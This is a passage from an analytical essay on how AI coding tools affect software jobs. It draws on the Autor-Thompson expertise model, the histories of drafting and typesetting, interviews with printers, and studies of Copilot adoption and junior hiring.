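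In their framework, a customer builds software when the total cost is lower than that of buying it. The cost of buying includes the subscription, integration, administration and the risk of being locked in. The cost of building includes programming, testing, moving the data, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures. Agents clearly reduce the cost of programming. If they don't reduce the other costs, building will make sense for narrow tools, such as a screen recorder, long before it makes sense for a payroll system. Malo and colleagues found 575 possible open-source alternatives to selected commercial products, and one project published 12 applications in 12 days, but they have not established that the 12 are complete or reliable.

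Homemade software could increase the total amount of programming, because a vendor writes a program once and sells it to many customers. Suppose a vendor spent 10,000 hours writing an expenses tool that 1,000 companies use. If each company instead spends 20 hours building a simpler version with an agent, together they spend 20,000 hours, twice the vendor's total. If the companies' own developers do this, developers as a group gain work, though those at the vendor lose it. But if finance managers do the work themselves, as marketing staff did with desktop publishing, developers lose the vendor's 10,000 hours and gain none.

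## Which skills keep their value when part of a job is automated?

When part of a job is automated, employment and pay can move in opposite directions. Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over much of the routine work of bookkeepers and stock clerks in the United States. The number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

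In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson attribute the difference between what happened to bookkeepers and stock clerks to which tasks computers took over. Bookkeepers lost basic recording but kept the work of finding out why two sets of accounts disagree, which takes training. Stock clerks lost record-keeping and price calculations, which had taken some training, and kept counting and shelving. If Autor and Thompson are right, anyone forecasting software jobs has to decide whether writing code is the easy part of the work or the hard part.

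### How the expertise model works

Autor and Thompson define expertise as an ability that a task requires and many workers lack. It earns extra pay only if somebody wants the result and few people can produce it. In an earlier lecture, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (2024), they compare a crossing guard, with median earnings of $36,370 a year, with an air traffic controller, who earns $137,380. Both prevent collisions. But a controller could do the guard's job tomorrow, while the guard would need long training to do the controller's.

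The model ranks tasks on a single scale of difficulty from 0 to 1. A worker whose expertise is *e* can do every task up to *e* and none above it. Generic tasks, such as greeting customers or packing light boxes, fall below the scale. Anyone can do them, and in the model, only people do them. Each occupation combines generic tasks with harder ones, up to a hardest task *h*, and everyone in the occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't do. Autor and Thompson's example is travel expenses, which professionals file themselves because only the traveler knows what each receipt was for.

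Machines take over tasks from the bottom of the scale upward. If *m* is the level they have reached, a person can do the job when

max(*e*, *m*) ≥ *h*

Suppose the hardest task in an occupation requires expertise of 0.6. While machines can do only tasks up to 0.4, a worker still needs expertise of 0.6 to enter it. The people who have it no longer spend time on the easier tasks, so they produce more and their pay rises. When machines reach 0.6, only generic tasks remain. Anyone can do the job, so newcomers arrive and pay drops at once to the level of other unskilled work. Pay can therefore rise for years and then collapse while the technology improves steadily, much as in Amodei's account of farming.

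Real machines don't automate tasks in strict order of difficulty, so Autor and Thompson's tests use the change in the average difficulty of an occupation's tasks. They also count the tasks, since an occupation with fewer tasks has less work to do, however hard that work is. Their predictions are all relative to other occupations.

| Change in the occupation | Pay | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take its easier tasks | Up | Down |
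| Machines take its harder tasks | Down | Up |
| It has fewer tasks, of the same average difficulty | Down | Down |

In the first two rows, pay and jobs move in opposite directions because the difficulty of the work affects how many people qualify. When automation removes the easy tasks, fewer people can do what remains, so employers pay each worker more and hire fewer.

This reasoning depends on Autor and Thompson's assumption that demand in every occupation responds strongly to lower prices, which rules out the kind of saturation that ended the growth of cotton weaving. They concede that the number of bookkeepers may have fallen simply because employers needed only so much bookkeeping. The rise in stock clerks also has a rival explanation, because online retailers built huge warehouses during the same decades and would have needed more people to count and shelve goods even if the work had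 not become easier.

### The test on 303 occupations

To test the model, Autor and Thompson scored the difficulty of each task by how rare the words in its description are in American school and college reading. The idea is that specialists use unusual words for things that other people seldom need to mention. The task descriptions came from the government's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 edition of O*NET. In lecture slides also titled *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) give the examples of making beds, which scores –10.93, and operating punchcard tabulating machines, which scores 11.31.

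Single tasks sometimes get odd scores. Singing a cappella gets 11.25, far above monitoring the arrival and departure of aircraft at 4.15, and managers score low because the descriptions of their work consist of vague phrases about preparing plans. Averages over whole occupations work better. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 16 percent more in 1980 and about 31 percent more in 2018.

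Autor and Thompson then used a language model to match 1977 tasks to 2018 tasks that meant the same thing but were worded differently. They counted unmatched 1977 tasks as removed and unmatched 2018 tasks as new. They measured the effect of the removals on an occupation's expertise as the average score of the tasks it kept minus the average score of all its original tasks.

Across the 303 occupations, pay and jobs moved in the predicted directions between 1980 and 2018. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise went with about 18 percent higher pay, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 percent fewer jobs over a decade. The number of tasks mattered separately. An increase of 10 percent went with about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more jobs.

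These are averages, and individual occupations vary widely around them. Changes in expertise alone account for less than 4 percent of the differences between occupations in pay growth and just over 2 percent of the differences in job growth, so the model can be right about the general tendency and still predict poorly for any one occupation. Autor and Thompson also can't say with confidence how much of the change in pay came from the same kinds of workers earning more or less, and how much came from a change in who holds the jobs.

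A further test comes closer to showing cause and effect. Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. About half of all tasks in 1977 were routine, and many of them later disappeared. Accounting clerks and payroll clerks earned similar pay in 1980, but Autor and Thompson predicted that expertise would rise by about two standard deviations for accounting clerks and fall by the same amount for payroll clerks. Pay rose relative to other occupations in those with a predicted gain in expertise, and fell in those with a predicted loss.

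Employment clearly matched the prediction only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations that had shrunk drastically: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and lathe and milling machine operators. They also had to leave out typists, mail carriers and bank tellers, because all the tasks listed for those occupations were routine, which left no remaining tasks to average. The model is therefore best supported for occupations that lose some of their tasks. It is of little use for predicting what happens to occupations that lose nearly all of them, which may include typesetters.

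### Drafters, typesetters and proofreaders

Autor and Thompson don't use drafters or typesetters as examples, but both occupations should be in the data, under their own names or inside a broader category, because the 303 occupations cover almost all civilian employment. Mechanical drafters appear in a 2018 table that the earlier lecture reproduces to illustrate a different approach. The table scores occupations by how well machine learning suits their tasks, and mechanical drafters share the top score with hotel concierges. These scores don't indicate whether drafters' pay would rise or fall.

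Proofreaders, the example closest to typesetting, fit the model well. In the older list of their tasks, the easiest was placing the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board, and one of the hardest was correcting errors. They lost easy tasks and kept the work of correcting errors. From 1980 to 2018, the number of proofreaders fell by 60 percent while their pay rose by 44 percent, compared with 20 percent for other occupations.

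Classifying the tasks that each tool took over from drafters and typesetters requires judgment. The table shows the model's predictions alongside the employment and pay records.

| Tool | What it took over | Easy or hard part | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD for flat drawings | Tracing, lettering, redrawing repeated parts | Mostly easy | Higher pay, fewer jobs | Jobs grew more slowly than in other occupations; early pay unknown |
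| Three-dimensional modeling | Working out each view and making the views agree | Hard | Lower pay, more jobs | Jobs fell 29% from 2006 to 2025; pay kept pace with prices |
| Computerized phototypesetting | Line endings, hyphenation, spacing, the linotype keyboard | Hard | Lower pay, more jobs | Typists entered the trade; jobs fell, then held steady; pay probably fell |
| Desktop publishing | Pasting up pages, running special equipment | Hard | Lower pay, more jobs | The occupation disappeared; designers and office staff set the type |

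The third column is open to dispute. Good lettering took years to learn, so a drafter in 1975 might not have called it easy. But the drafters who remained after CAD still needed to know materials, fasteners and building methods, and lettering would not have helped them with that.

The prediction for flat CAD is fairly accurate. The number of drafting jobs rose by about 6 percent between 1979 and 1990, while employment in other occupations rose by about 24 percent in the 1980s, so drafting shrank relative to the rest of the economy. In phototypesetting, typists could enter the trade, as the model implies, but the number of jobs did not rise as predicted. The prediction about jobs is clearly wrong for three-dimensional modeling and desktop publishing.

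The model's prediction of more jobs comes true only if the people newly able to do the work take it up as their occupation. Many did so in taxi driving, where phones made it easier to find routes and passengers. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs more than tripled between 1980 and 2018, and their pay grew a little less than other people's. Newcomers who drove passengers for a living were counted as taxi drivers in the statistics. But when desktop publishing let marketing assistants lay out brochures, they didn't become typesetters, because a layout took only an afternoon and they already had other jobs.

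Autor and Thompson assume that when part of a job is automated, workers in the occupation must still do the remaining tasks. That assumption failed in drafting, where engineers took on the remaining tasks, and in typesetting, where designers did. When a tool automates the hard part of a job, outsiders as well as beginners can do the easy part. If the easy part is small enough to fit into an outsider's day, and the outsider is the one who wanted the result, the occupation can shrink even though more people than ever are doing its work.

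The steady pay of the remaining drafters and desktop publishers still needs explaining. Losing tasks to other occupations should lower both pay and jobs. If the people who stayed had the harder tasks, that would raise pay and lower jobs further. Together, the two effects could explain the steep fall in jobs and the flat pay. But two effects combined can be made to fit many outcomes, so this is only weak support for the model.

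### Deskilling and upgrading

Sociologists were arguing about automation and skill long before Autor and Thompson. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) makes the classic case for deskilling, a fall in the skill a job requires or in the worker's control over it. In *Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs in the Printing Industry*, Lewis (1997) summarizes Braverman's argument that managers bring in machines to separate the planning of work from its execution, and that the craft worker's knowledge moves into the machine, along with the power that came with it.

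Mike Cooley, a design engineer and trade unionist at the British firm Lucas Aerospace, made a similar argument about CAD in his book *Architect or Bee?* (1980). He feared that computers would do to designers and drafters what earlier machines had done to manual workers, by breaking up their work and setting its pace. He also feared that employers would put office staff on shifts to keep expensive equipment running all day. Cooley thought this could be avoided, and wanted engineers to design systems that relied on the user's skill instead of replacing it.

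The price of the equipment was important to Cooley's argument, but it fell quickly, so employers soon had less reason to keep drafters at the machines around the clock. Drafters' pay also didn't divide as he might have expected. But he worried most that drafters would lose control over their work, which pay figures don't measure.

Other writers, including Larry Hirschhorn and Shoshana Zuboff in the 1980s, argued that computers could upgrade jobs by creating complex new work that demanded more education. Kenneth Spenner found mixed effects and separated two meanings of skill, the complexity of the work and the worker's control over it. That distinction makes many of the disagreements easier to follow, because a job can become more complex while the person doing it has less control. Autor and Thompson measure something close to complexity but don't measure control.

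The best statistical evidence for deskilling comes from printing. Wallace and Kalleberg (1982), in *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft*, studied the industry from 1931 to 1978 and found that skill levels fell, largely because firms moved to techniques that used more machinery and less labor. They argue that falling profit margins after the Second World War led large printers to adopt computerized typesetting, which made the work routine. Their period ends before desktop publishing, so the decline they describe came with tape and film typesetting. In their account, strong unions had protected printers' skill and power, and one industry's history can't fully separate the effect of the machines from that of weaker unions.

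*The Eclipse of Craft* (Kalleberg, Wallace and colleagues, 1987) focused on newspapers. According to Lewis, it found that far fewer composing-room workers were left, and that many now did only paste-up. In terms of the expertise model, newspapers had removed the hard tasks and kept an easy one. Paste-up needed a steady hand, but not a compositor's years of training.

### Printers learning the computer in 1995

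A decade later Lewis, who taught vocational education at the University of Minnesota, asked printers how computers were affecting their skills. In the spring of 1995 he interviewed 48 people, most of them workers and managers at six printing firms in the Midwest. The rest included a union official and two college instructors. He focused on strippers, whose trade was closely related to typesetting. They worked at light tables, cutting and layering film negatives of text and pictures into complete pages, which the firm used to make printing plates. Computers were taking over this work at all six firms.

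The strippers who stayed at the light table found that their work got worse. One of them, Dave, said his firm now had him repair mistakes from the computer because that was cheaper than running the job again. He found the repairs a nuisance and no challenge. Tom, at another firm, had refused to switch to the computer and described his remaining work as easy corrections done in a hurry. Several strippers compared the old job to a puzzle. Braverman's account and the expertise model both fit these men well, because the computer had taken the hard pages and left the simple repairs.

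Workers who switched to computers were divided. Samson described the change as "like jumping off a cliff into a fog" and had about six months of headaches and bad sleep. He had controlled the film with his own hands at the light table, but now he typed in numbers and felt helpless when the result came out wrong. Pete, at the same firm, enjoyed having new problems to solve every day. A worker at another firm said that stripping had become monotonous and that the computer was much more challenging. A person's work could evidently become more complex while giving them less control.

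Lewis heard repeatedly that printing was harder to learn than computing. The supervisor of the new electronic department at a 700-worker firm told him that it was easier to teach computing to a printer than printing to someone who knew computers. The supervisor had moved from printing to computing himself, so he had reason to think so, but other firms acted as if they agreed. One manager hired young people who were quick with computers and put experienced, highly paid strippers beside them because the newcomers lacked depth. Jake, a former stripping supervisor at a firm full of young college graduates, constantly got questions about printing from his colleagues.

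Tom said newcomers off the street could learn which buttons to press but wouldn't know why. His example was trapping, in which a printer makes neighboring colors overlap slightly so that no white gap shows if the paper shifts on the press. A person who has never seen a badly printed page has no reason to check for trapping.

One worker disagreed, saying that strippers had once needed 15 or 20 years of experience but that anyone could now do the job because the computer produced the film. Similarly, the industry advisers to one printing college told it to drop most of its traditional courses on preparing pages, except where a skill applied to both traditional and computer methods. Lewis concluded that there were winners and losers, and that how much skill people had lost depended a good deal on how they saw it.

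Lewis spoke mainly to people who still had jobs or ran the firms, so his interviews leave out some of the workers who lost their jobs. One of the six firms had fired many of its strippers. He also studied the trade midway through the change, when knowledge of printing was especially useful because the software was new and customers had begun to send in pages they had laid out themselves. These files often had faults, so printers created a new task called preflighting, which meant checking each file before making film from it.

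Preflighting, in which prepress experts checked files that outsiders had produced with a new tool, closely resembles reviewing AI-written code. It rewarded the experts' hard-to-teach skill for a time, but there was too little checking to replace the production work. The skill kept its value for only some of the people who had it, and prepress shops still lost most of their jobs.

### Is writing code the hard part?

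*Beyond Job Displacement*, a later essay by Autor and Thompson, applies their model to software and concludes that which skills keep their value depends on the developer. Senior engineers spend part of their time writing standard code, looking up syntax and doing routine debugging, which are easy for them. AI takes over those tasks and leaves architecture, design and difficult problems, so their pay should rise. Writing code that works is the hardest thing junior engineers do and the main reason to hire them. AI takes over this expert part of their job, so their pay should fall.

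Automating the same tasks can make one job harder on average and another easier. For example, five software tasks might be rated for difficulty as follows: reporting progress (1), writing routine code (2), routine debugging (3), reviewing other people's work (4) and designing the system (5). A senior engineer does all five, with an average difficulty of 3. A junior engineer does the first three, with an average of 2. If an agent takes over the routine code and the debugging, the senior's average rises to 3.3 and the junior's falls to 1.

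Autor and Thompson add that there may be more entry-level jobs, since people who know what they want to build but lack technical skill could now enter the field. The example suggests a problem with this prediction, because after the agent has taken two tasks, the junior engineer has only progress reports left, and nobody hires an engineer just to write those. The number of jobs can grow only if the remaining easy work fills a week, as driving does for a taxi driver.

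Junior developers say that entry is getting harder, the reverse of the prediction. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), one said that companies ask for more because AI now writes the code that juniors used to write. Only two of those interviewed blamed AI directly, and others described a generally tight job market, so this is thin evidence about the cause. But employers may well be changing the mix of tasks in junior jobs instead of leaving beginners with the easy tasks that remain. The job postings in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) suggest that firms are changing both the content of jobs and where they hire, and that these changes differ by seniority. If a junior now has to review an agent's work from the first day, the hardest task in the job has become harder, and fewer beginners will qualify.

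For people the government classifies as computer programmers, writing code is the hard part of the job throughout their careers. An AI agent can do nearly every task listed for their occupation, which makes them similar to the typists whom Autor and Thompson had to leave out of their test.

Making a feature with an agent won't turn a product manager into a developer, just as making a brochure didn't turn a marketing assistant into a typesetter. How much work this takes from developers depends on what remains after the code is written. If the manager only has to try out the feature, they can do that in an afternoon, but if the remaining work includes security, old data and failures that show up a month later, they will still need someone who understands those problems.

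This understanding corresponds to Tom's knowledge of trapping, and developers have mostly acquired it by writing code. The expertise model leaves out this learning because it treats each worker's expertise as fixed from the start. For apprentice compositors and young architects, the easy work was partly training for the hard work. If agents do the easy coding, senior engineers' pay may rise at first for the reason Autor and Thompson give, and later also because few people have had the chance to become senior engineers.

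Autor and Thompson recognize in their essay that firms can't all hire only people who gained their experience somewhere else. They expect new training arrangements to appear if experienced workers are valuable enough, and mention apprenticeships, medical residencies and flight simulators as models. But such arrangements cost money, and a firm that pays for the training can lose the trained engineer to a competitor. Printing unions used to run schools taught by their senior members. A shop steward told Lewis that the unions could no longer keep up once desktop publishing software began to change so often, and agents are changing faster than that software did.

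A job can get worse in some ways even as the worker's skills become more valuable. In the study Schieferdecker cites, a growing share of developers felt that part of their working experience had worsened, as Samson did with the computer. Supervising an agent may take more knowledge than writing the code but give the developer less control over the result.

Senior engineers' advantage also depends on machines being unable to do the hardest task. Autor and Thompson recall that in chess and Go, a person and a computer playing together could beat either one alone for a short period, until the person's help became unnecessary. In the model, pay rises until machines can do the hardest task, so high pay for software architects now would fit both Schieferdecker's forecast and Amodei's.

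## What AI coding tools have done to software hiring so far

When large companies began using GitHub Copilot in 2023 and 2024, they hired fewer technical workers than they otherwise would have. Copilot is an AI assistant that completes lines of code as a developer types and answers questions in a chat window. The reduction in hiring was largest for junior people whose jobs consisted largely of writing code, and the companies did not push out more of their existing workers. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) found this by following 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 38 percent of the US programming workforce, from January 2021 to June 2025.

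### Contract dates as an experiment

Comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't gives misleading answers, because the buyers were larger and had hired in a rush in 2021. Raymond and Dillon compared the two groups before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and found that hiring at the buyers had fallen by about 10 percent relative to the other firms, while their technical headcount had risen by about 7 percent. The boom had left the buyers with more staff, and their hiring dropped more when it ended. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about AI from the same firms, depending on whether they counted hires or employees.

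Raymond and Dillon therefore looked for something that led some firms to buy Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, and they used the dates of the firms' contract reviews with GitHub. All the firms in the sample already paid for GitHub, the platform where their developers stored and reviewed code. At big companies, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to approve a new tool before developers can install it, and these staff met GitHub's salespeople on scheduled dates to review the contract. GitHub already had the dates in its records in December 2022, a month before the business version of Copilot went on sale. A firm with a review in early 2023 could conveniently buy Copilot then, while a firm with a review a year later had to wait or go to extra trouble.

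The reviews affected when firms bought Copilot. Before their review, about 4 percent of firms without Copilot adopted it each month, and that rate jumped in the month of the review. A year after its review, a firm was about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for a review, and its monthly technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower.

The 7.6 percent is an average over all the reviewed firms, including those that would have bought Copilot anyway and those that still hadn't. If a review changed hiring only by leading firms to adopt Copilot, the whole drop must come from the fifth or so of firms that it led to adopt. In logarithms, the effect on those firms is

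change in hiring ÷ change in adoption = –0.079 ÷ 0.193 = –0.41

which is a fall of about 34 percent. The same calculation with quarterly data gives the study's headline figure, a fall of 29 percent, or from about 55 technical hires per firm per quarter to 39.

The 7.6 percent estimate is more certain than the 29 percent estimate for adopting firms. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 29 percent runs from a fall of about 61 percent to a rise of about 9 percent, so the true effect could be zero. But the other checks support a real decline. Reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on hiring, which rules out contract reviews simply coinciding with budget cuts. Hiring of accountants didn't fall after the later reviews, so the firms had not frozen all office hiring. The firms also advertised about 14 percent fewer technical jobs, and each advertisement stayed up about as long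 as before, so they wanted fewer people and were not just struggling to find them.

The number of people leaving technical jobs did not detectably change, though the data can rule out only an increase of more than about 12 percent. Total technical headcount did not detectably change either, but the study could not reliably detect the effect of a hiring cut this size within a year. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so hiring 7.6 percent fewer would mean 16 fewer people over a year, or 2 percent of the technical staff.

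### The jobs that closed

To find out which hires had disappeared, Raymond and Dillon had a language model read descriptions of positions that began between 2018 and 2022 and estimate how much of each job was writing, testing, documenting and debugging code. These tasks made up 47 percent of a software engineer's described duties and 36 percent of an application developer's, compared with 7 percent for systems engineers and 5 percent for engineers who design hardware.

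Hiring fell in jobs that were both junior and heavy on coding, and neither factor alone predicted where it fell. Firms that adopted Copilot because of a review hired about 40 percent fewer junior software engineers. Their hiring of experienced software engineers, and of systems and infrastructure engineers, did not detectably fall. Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical hires went into the four roles with the most coding. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption cut this share to 52 percent.

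Part of the explanation is the kind of code beginners used to write. *Verification-Conditioned Use* lists small scripts, minor code cleanup, and simple programs for adding and changing records as traditional intern and junior work that is now among the tasks developers most often give to AI. These tasks are easy to describe, hand over and check. An experienced engineer's coding is harder to separate from decisions about the system it belongs to.

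The firms also became choosier about experienced engineers. After a review, new recruits had on average about 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. The direction of this change is more believable than its size. These are averages over all reviewed firms, so if only a fifth of them had changed their behavior, their recruits would have needed six or seven more years since their first degree to produce the average. Either chance inflated the figures or the reviews also affected recruitment in some other way.

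This pattern contradicts part of the expertise model. Autor and Thompson thought that automating the hard part of junior coding jobs might open them to more people, but in these firms the jobs became scarcer, and the education and experience of the juniors hired hardly changed.

The results have several limits. The average firm was 47 years old and had more than 8,000 employees, so the findings may not apply to start-ups, which might use cheaper coding to expand. The employment data come mainly from LinkedIn profiles. The data stop in June 2025, before coding agents spread through large companies, so they show the effect of a tool that helps a person write code rather than one that does whole tasks. Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot and supplied the records of who bought it. A finding that Copilot shuts out beginners is awkward for Microsoft,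 but it also suggests the product saves labor, so it is unclear which result would have suited the company better.

The study also can't show whether managers hired less because Copilot had already saved work or because they expected it to. They may have expected more savings than it had delivered. *Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of research, lists trials of AI coding tools with very different results. Productivity rose 56 percent in a vendor's trial with 95 developers and 26 percent in a field experiment with 4,867. But in a trial by the evaluation group METR, early-2025 tools made sixteen experienced developers 19 percent slower.

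### The slump that began before Copilot

Technical hiring at these firms started to fall in March 2022, ten months before businesses could buy Copilot. At firms that never bought it, monthly hires also fell, from 2.7 percent of technical staff in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Interest rates rose quickly in 2022, companies were correcting for their pandemic hiring, and an American tax change stopped them from deducting the full cost of developing software in the year they spent it.

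Raymond and Dillon estimate how much of the fall in technical hiring was due to Copilot. Average hiring across all their firms fell from 55.3 technical workers a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. Copilot accounts for 10 percent of the fall if they apply only the average effect of a contract review. The share is 19 percent if they count only the firms that adopted Copilot because of a review and use the larger effect estimated for those firms. It is 51 percent if they assume that every firm with Copilot reacted as strongly. The other adopters may have reacted more strongly or more weakly, so 51 percent is not a strict upper limit, but on this evidence about half of the fall or more had other causes.

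A slump and a new tool can also reinforce each other. Design firms cut drafters when construction collapsed after 2008, then rehired only some of them. Software firms that cut junior hiring because interest rates were high may likewise find, when they want to expand again, that an AI assistant does part of the work juniors did. The decomposition treats the two causes as separate, so it can't capture this effect.

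### Young workers outside the software industry

The best-known evidence on beginners, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), covers the whole economy. It uses monthly ADP payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers and ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by 11 percent, while the number in the other three fifths grew by 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. For software alone, *Vibe Coding* reports that junior developers' employment fell by 20 percent between its peak in late 2022 and September 2025.

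As at the Copilot firms, the cause was less hiring, not more departures. Departure rates fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed occupations as among those in the least exposed. Layoffs may still be rising in places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from Californian unemployment claims that exposed workers with degrees are losing their jobs more often.

The gap remains when they leave out computer occupations and technology firms, so the slump in the technology industry can't fully explain it. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap between the most and least exposed occupations at 18 percentage points, and adjusting for remote work reduces it only to 15. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts it to 9 points, and adjusting for all three factors together leaves 8 points, which is not distinguishable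 from zero. They don't think this rules out an effect of AI, because AI may replace the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. But the result could also reflect a decline in demand for new graduates that has little to do with AI.

The timing is ambiguous too. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points, of which roughly 13 only reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 came after November 2022, and the decline continued after interest rates had stopped rising.

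ADP's customers may also not be representative of all employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for the youngest workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's large household survey. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health care and public administration. Within professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. About half of all software developers work in computer systems design, finance and insurance, or software publishing, so the evidence for a decline is stronger in the industries that employ many developers than in the economy as a whole.

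Amodei expects the losses to spread from beginners to experienced workers, but there is little sign of this in the payroll data so far. Among workers aged 35 and over, the most exposed occupations did about as well as the least exposed. The evidence for 26- to 30-year-olds is less clear. In a sample of firms that ADP followed from 2021, those in the most exposed occupations fell 7 points behind, but in a sample going back to 2018 the gap was 5 points and could be due to chance.

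### Denmark and other contrary evidence

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) finds that young workers in exposed occupations also lost ground in Denmark, but not because their employers had adopted AI. The researchers surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in eleven occupations including software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots hired and lost early-career workers at the same rates as those that didn't. Workers who used chatbots earned no more and worked no fewer hours than similar workers who didn't, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

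The two studies measure different things. The Danish one covers general chatbots and stops in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. Even where employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, supplied them and provided training, only 28 percent of workers used one every day. By contrast, a company that buys Copilot usually gives it to most of its technical staff.

The method may also matter. Humlum and Vestergaard compare adopters with non-adopters, allowing for how each had fared before. This works if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path, but Raymond and Dillon found that this was not true of the large firms they studied. The comparison would also miss AI's effect if every firm, with or without chatbots, hired fewer beginners because its managers expected AI to do the work soon. Still, the Danish results are a serious problem for anyone who attributes the whole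 decline in young people's jobs to AI, since data from 7,000 workplaces should have shown at least some difference.

Earlier evidence on programming was favorable to workers. In *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong followed freelancers on a large online platform from May 2022 to October 2023. After ChatGPT's release, web developers got more work and earned more, while translators got less work and earned less. They argue that better AI at first makes each freelancer more productive, but past some point mostly takes away customers. In their view, translation had reached that point and web development had not. Because the data end in October 2023, they can't show whether web development has reached it since.

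Remote work is another rival explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Using online profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened considerably after accounting for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the method as closely as they could on payroll records and still found the link. The difference seems to come from the data. Neither group claims to have isolated the effect of AI.

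### Programmers and developers in the official figures

Government figures separate computer programmers, who mainly write code, from software developers, who are supposed to design it. The table combines the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures with the programmers' pay range from Wagedex's *Computer Programmers Salary*, which repeats data from the Bureau's wage survey.

| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
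|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 121,200 (2024) | 1,717,800 (2025) |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $100,390 | $135,980 |
| Lowest-paid tenth earn less than | $57,710 | $82,460 |
| Highest-paid tenth earn more than | $160,460 | $214,670 |
| Official job forecast | –6% by 2034 | +10% by 2035 |

Developers earn 35 percent more than programmers at the median, while engineers and architects earn 45 to 50 percent more than drafters. Both software occupations usually require a bachelor's degree, so a programmer can become a developer without the years of college that a drafter needs to become an engineer. Programmers' median pay rose 1.7 percent in the year to May 2025, a little less than prices.

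The number of programmers was falling long before AI could write code. Household survey data from FRED show that the number working full time fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 492,000 in 2003, a 29 percent drop after the dot-com boom collapsed. It was still only 485,000 in 2007. Some programmers probably took the title of developer, but the pattern resembles that of drafters after 2008, whose numbers fell sharply in a slump and recovered little afterward.

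The Bureau of Labor Statistics has lowered its forecast for developer jobs. Its previous forecast, which O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* still gives, was that they would grow 16 percent from 2024 to 2034, reaching 1,961,400. The new forecast is 1,892,600 jobs in 2035, about 69,000 fewer than the old one gave for 2034. The Bureau's published case studies on how it allows for AI are based on what its staff knew in June 2024, before coding agents could do long tasks.

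The Bureau's last three forecasts for drafters were too high by 20 to 25 percentage points. If its forecast for developers were too high by the same amount, the number of jobs would fall by 10 to 15 percent instead of growing by 10 percent, leaving about 1.5 million in 2035. This only illustrates how wrong such forecasts can be, since the forecast for developers could also be too low.

### Whether drafting and typesetting closed to beginners

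New technology doesn't always hurt beginners most. Raymond and Dillon cite research showing that factory automation displaced existing workers in the Netherlands, while robots in Germany mainly reduced openings for young people. Their own results look more like the German case.

Drafting could have shrunk in the German way, with employers leaving vacancies unfilled instead of dismissing people. The Bureau expects 14,400 drafting openings each year, nearly all to replace people who leave, which is about 8 percent of the occupation. Between 2006 and 2025 the number of drafters fell by an average of 1.8 percent a year. If people had left at today's rate throughout, employers could have made the whole reduction by leaving fewer than one in four vacancies unfilled. But between 2008 and 2012 the number fell by nearly 6 percent a year, at a time when few people quit voluntarily, so there must have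 been layoffs too. Data on drafters' ages over those years would show how much of the decline fell on beginners, but the job counts don't include ages.

Desktop publishing shrank too fast for normal departures alone to explain the decline. The number of desktop publishers fell by about 9 percent a year between 2005 and 2020, while the Bureau's current figures imply that only about 7 percent leave each year. Even if employers had hired nobody, some workers would have had to leave sooner than they otherwise would have.

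The number of printing apprentices fell by a quarter during the 1950s, while the number of compositors held steady or rose slightly. The number of compositors didn't drop until the 1960s. The apprentice figures include other printing trades, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a trade can start to decline ten years before its headcount falls.

In typesetting, the six-year apprenticeship gave way to an easier route for women who could type, until desktop publishing ended that route too. Software may yet develop an easier way in for people who can direct an AI agent but have never learned to program. Copilot had not created one by June 2025 at the firms Raymond and Dillon studied, where the schooling and prior experience of junior recruits had not changed.

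The closest historical counterpart of the junior software engineer is probably the graduate in an architect's office, who drew details for a few years before designing anything. A software company that hires fewer juniors reduces its future supply of senior engineers unless other firms train them, whereas an engineering firm could hire fewer drafters without reducing its supply of engineers, because engineers were trained separately at universities.

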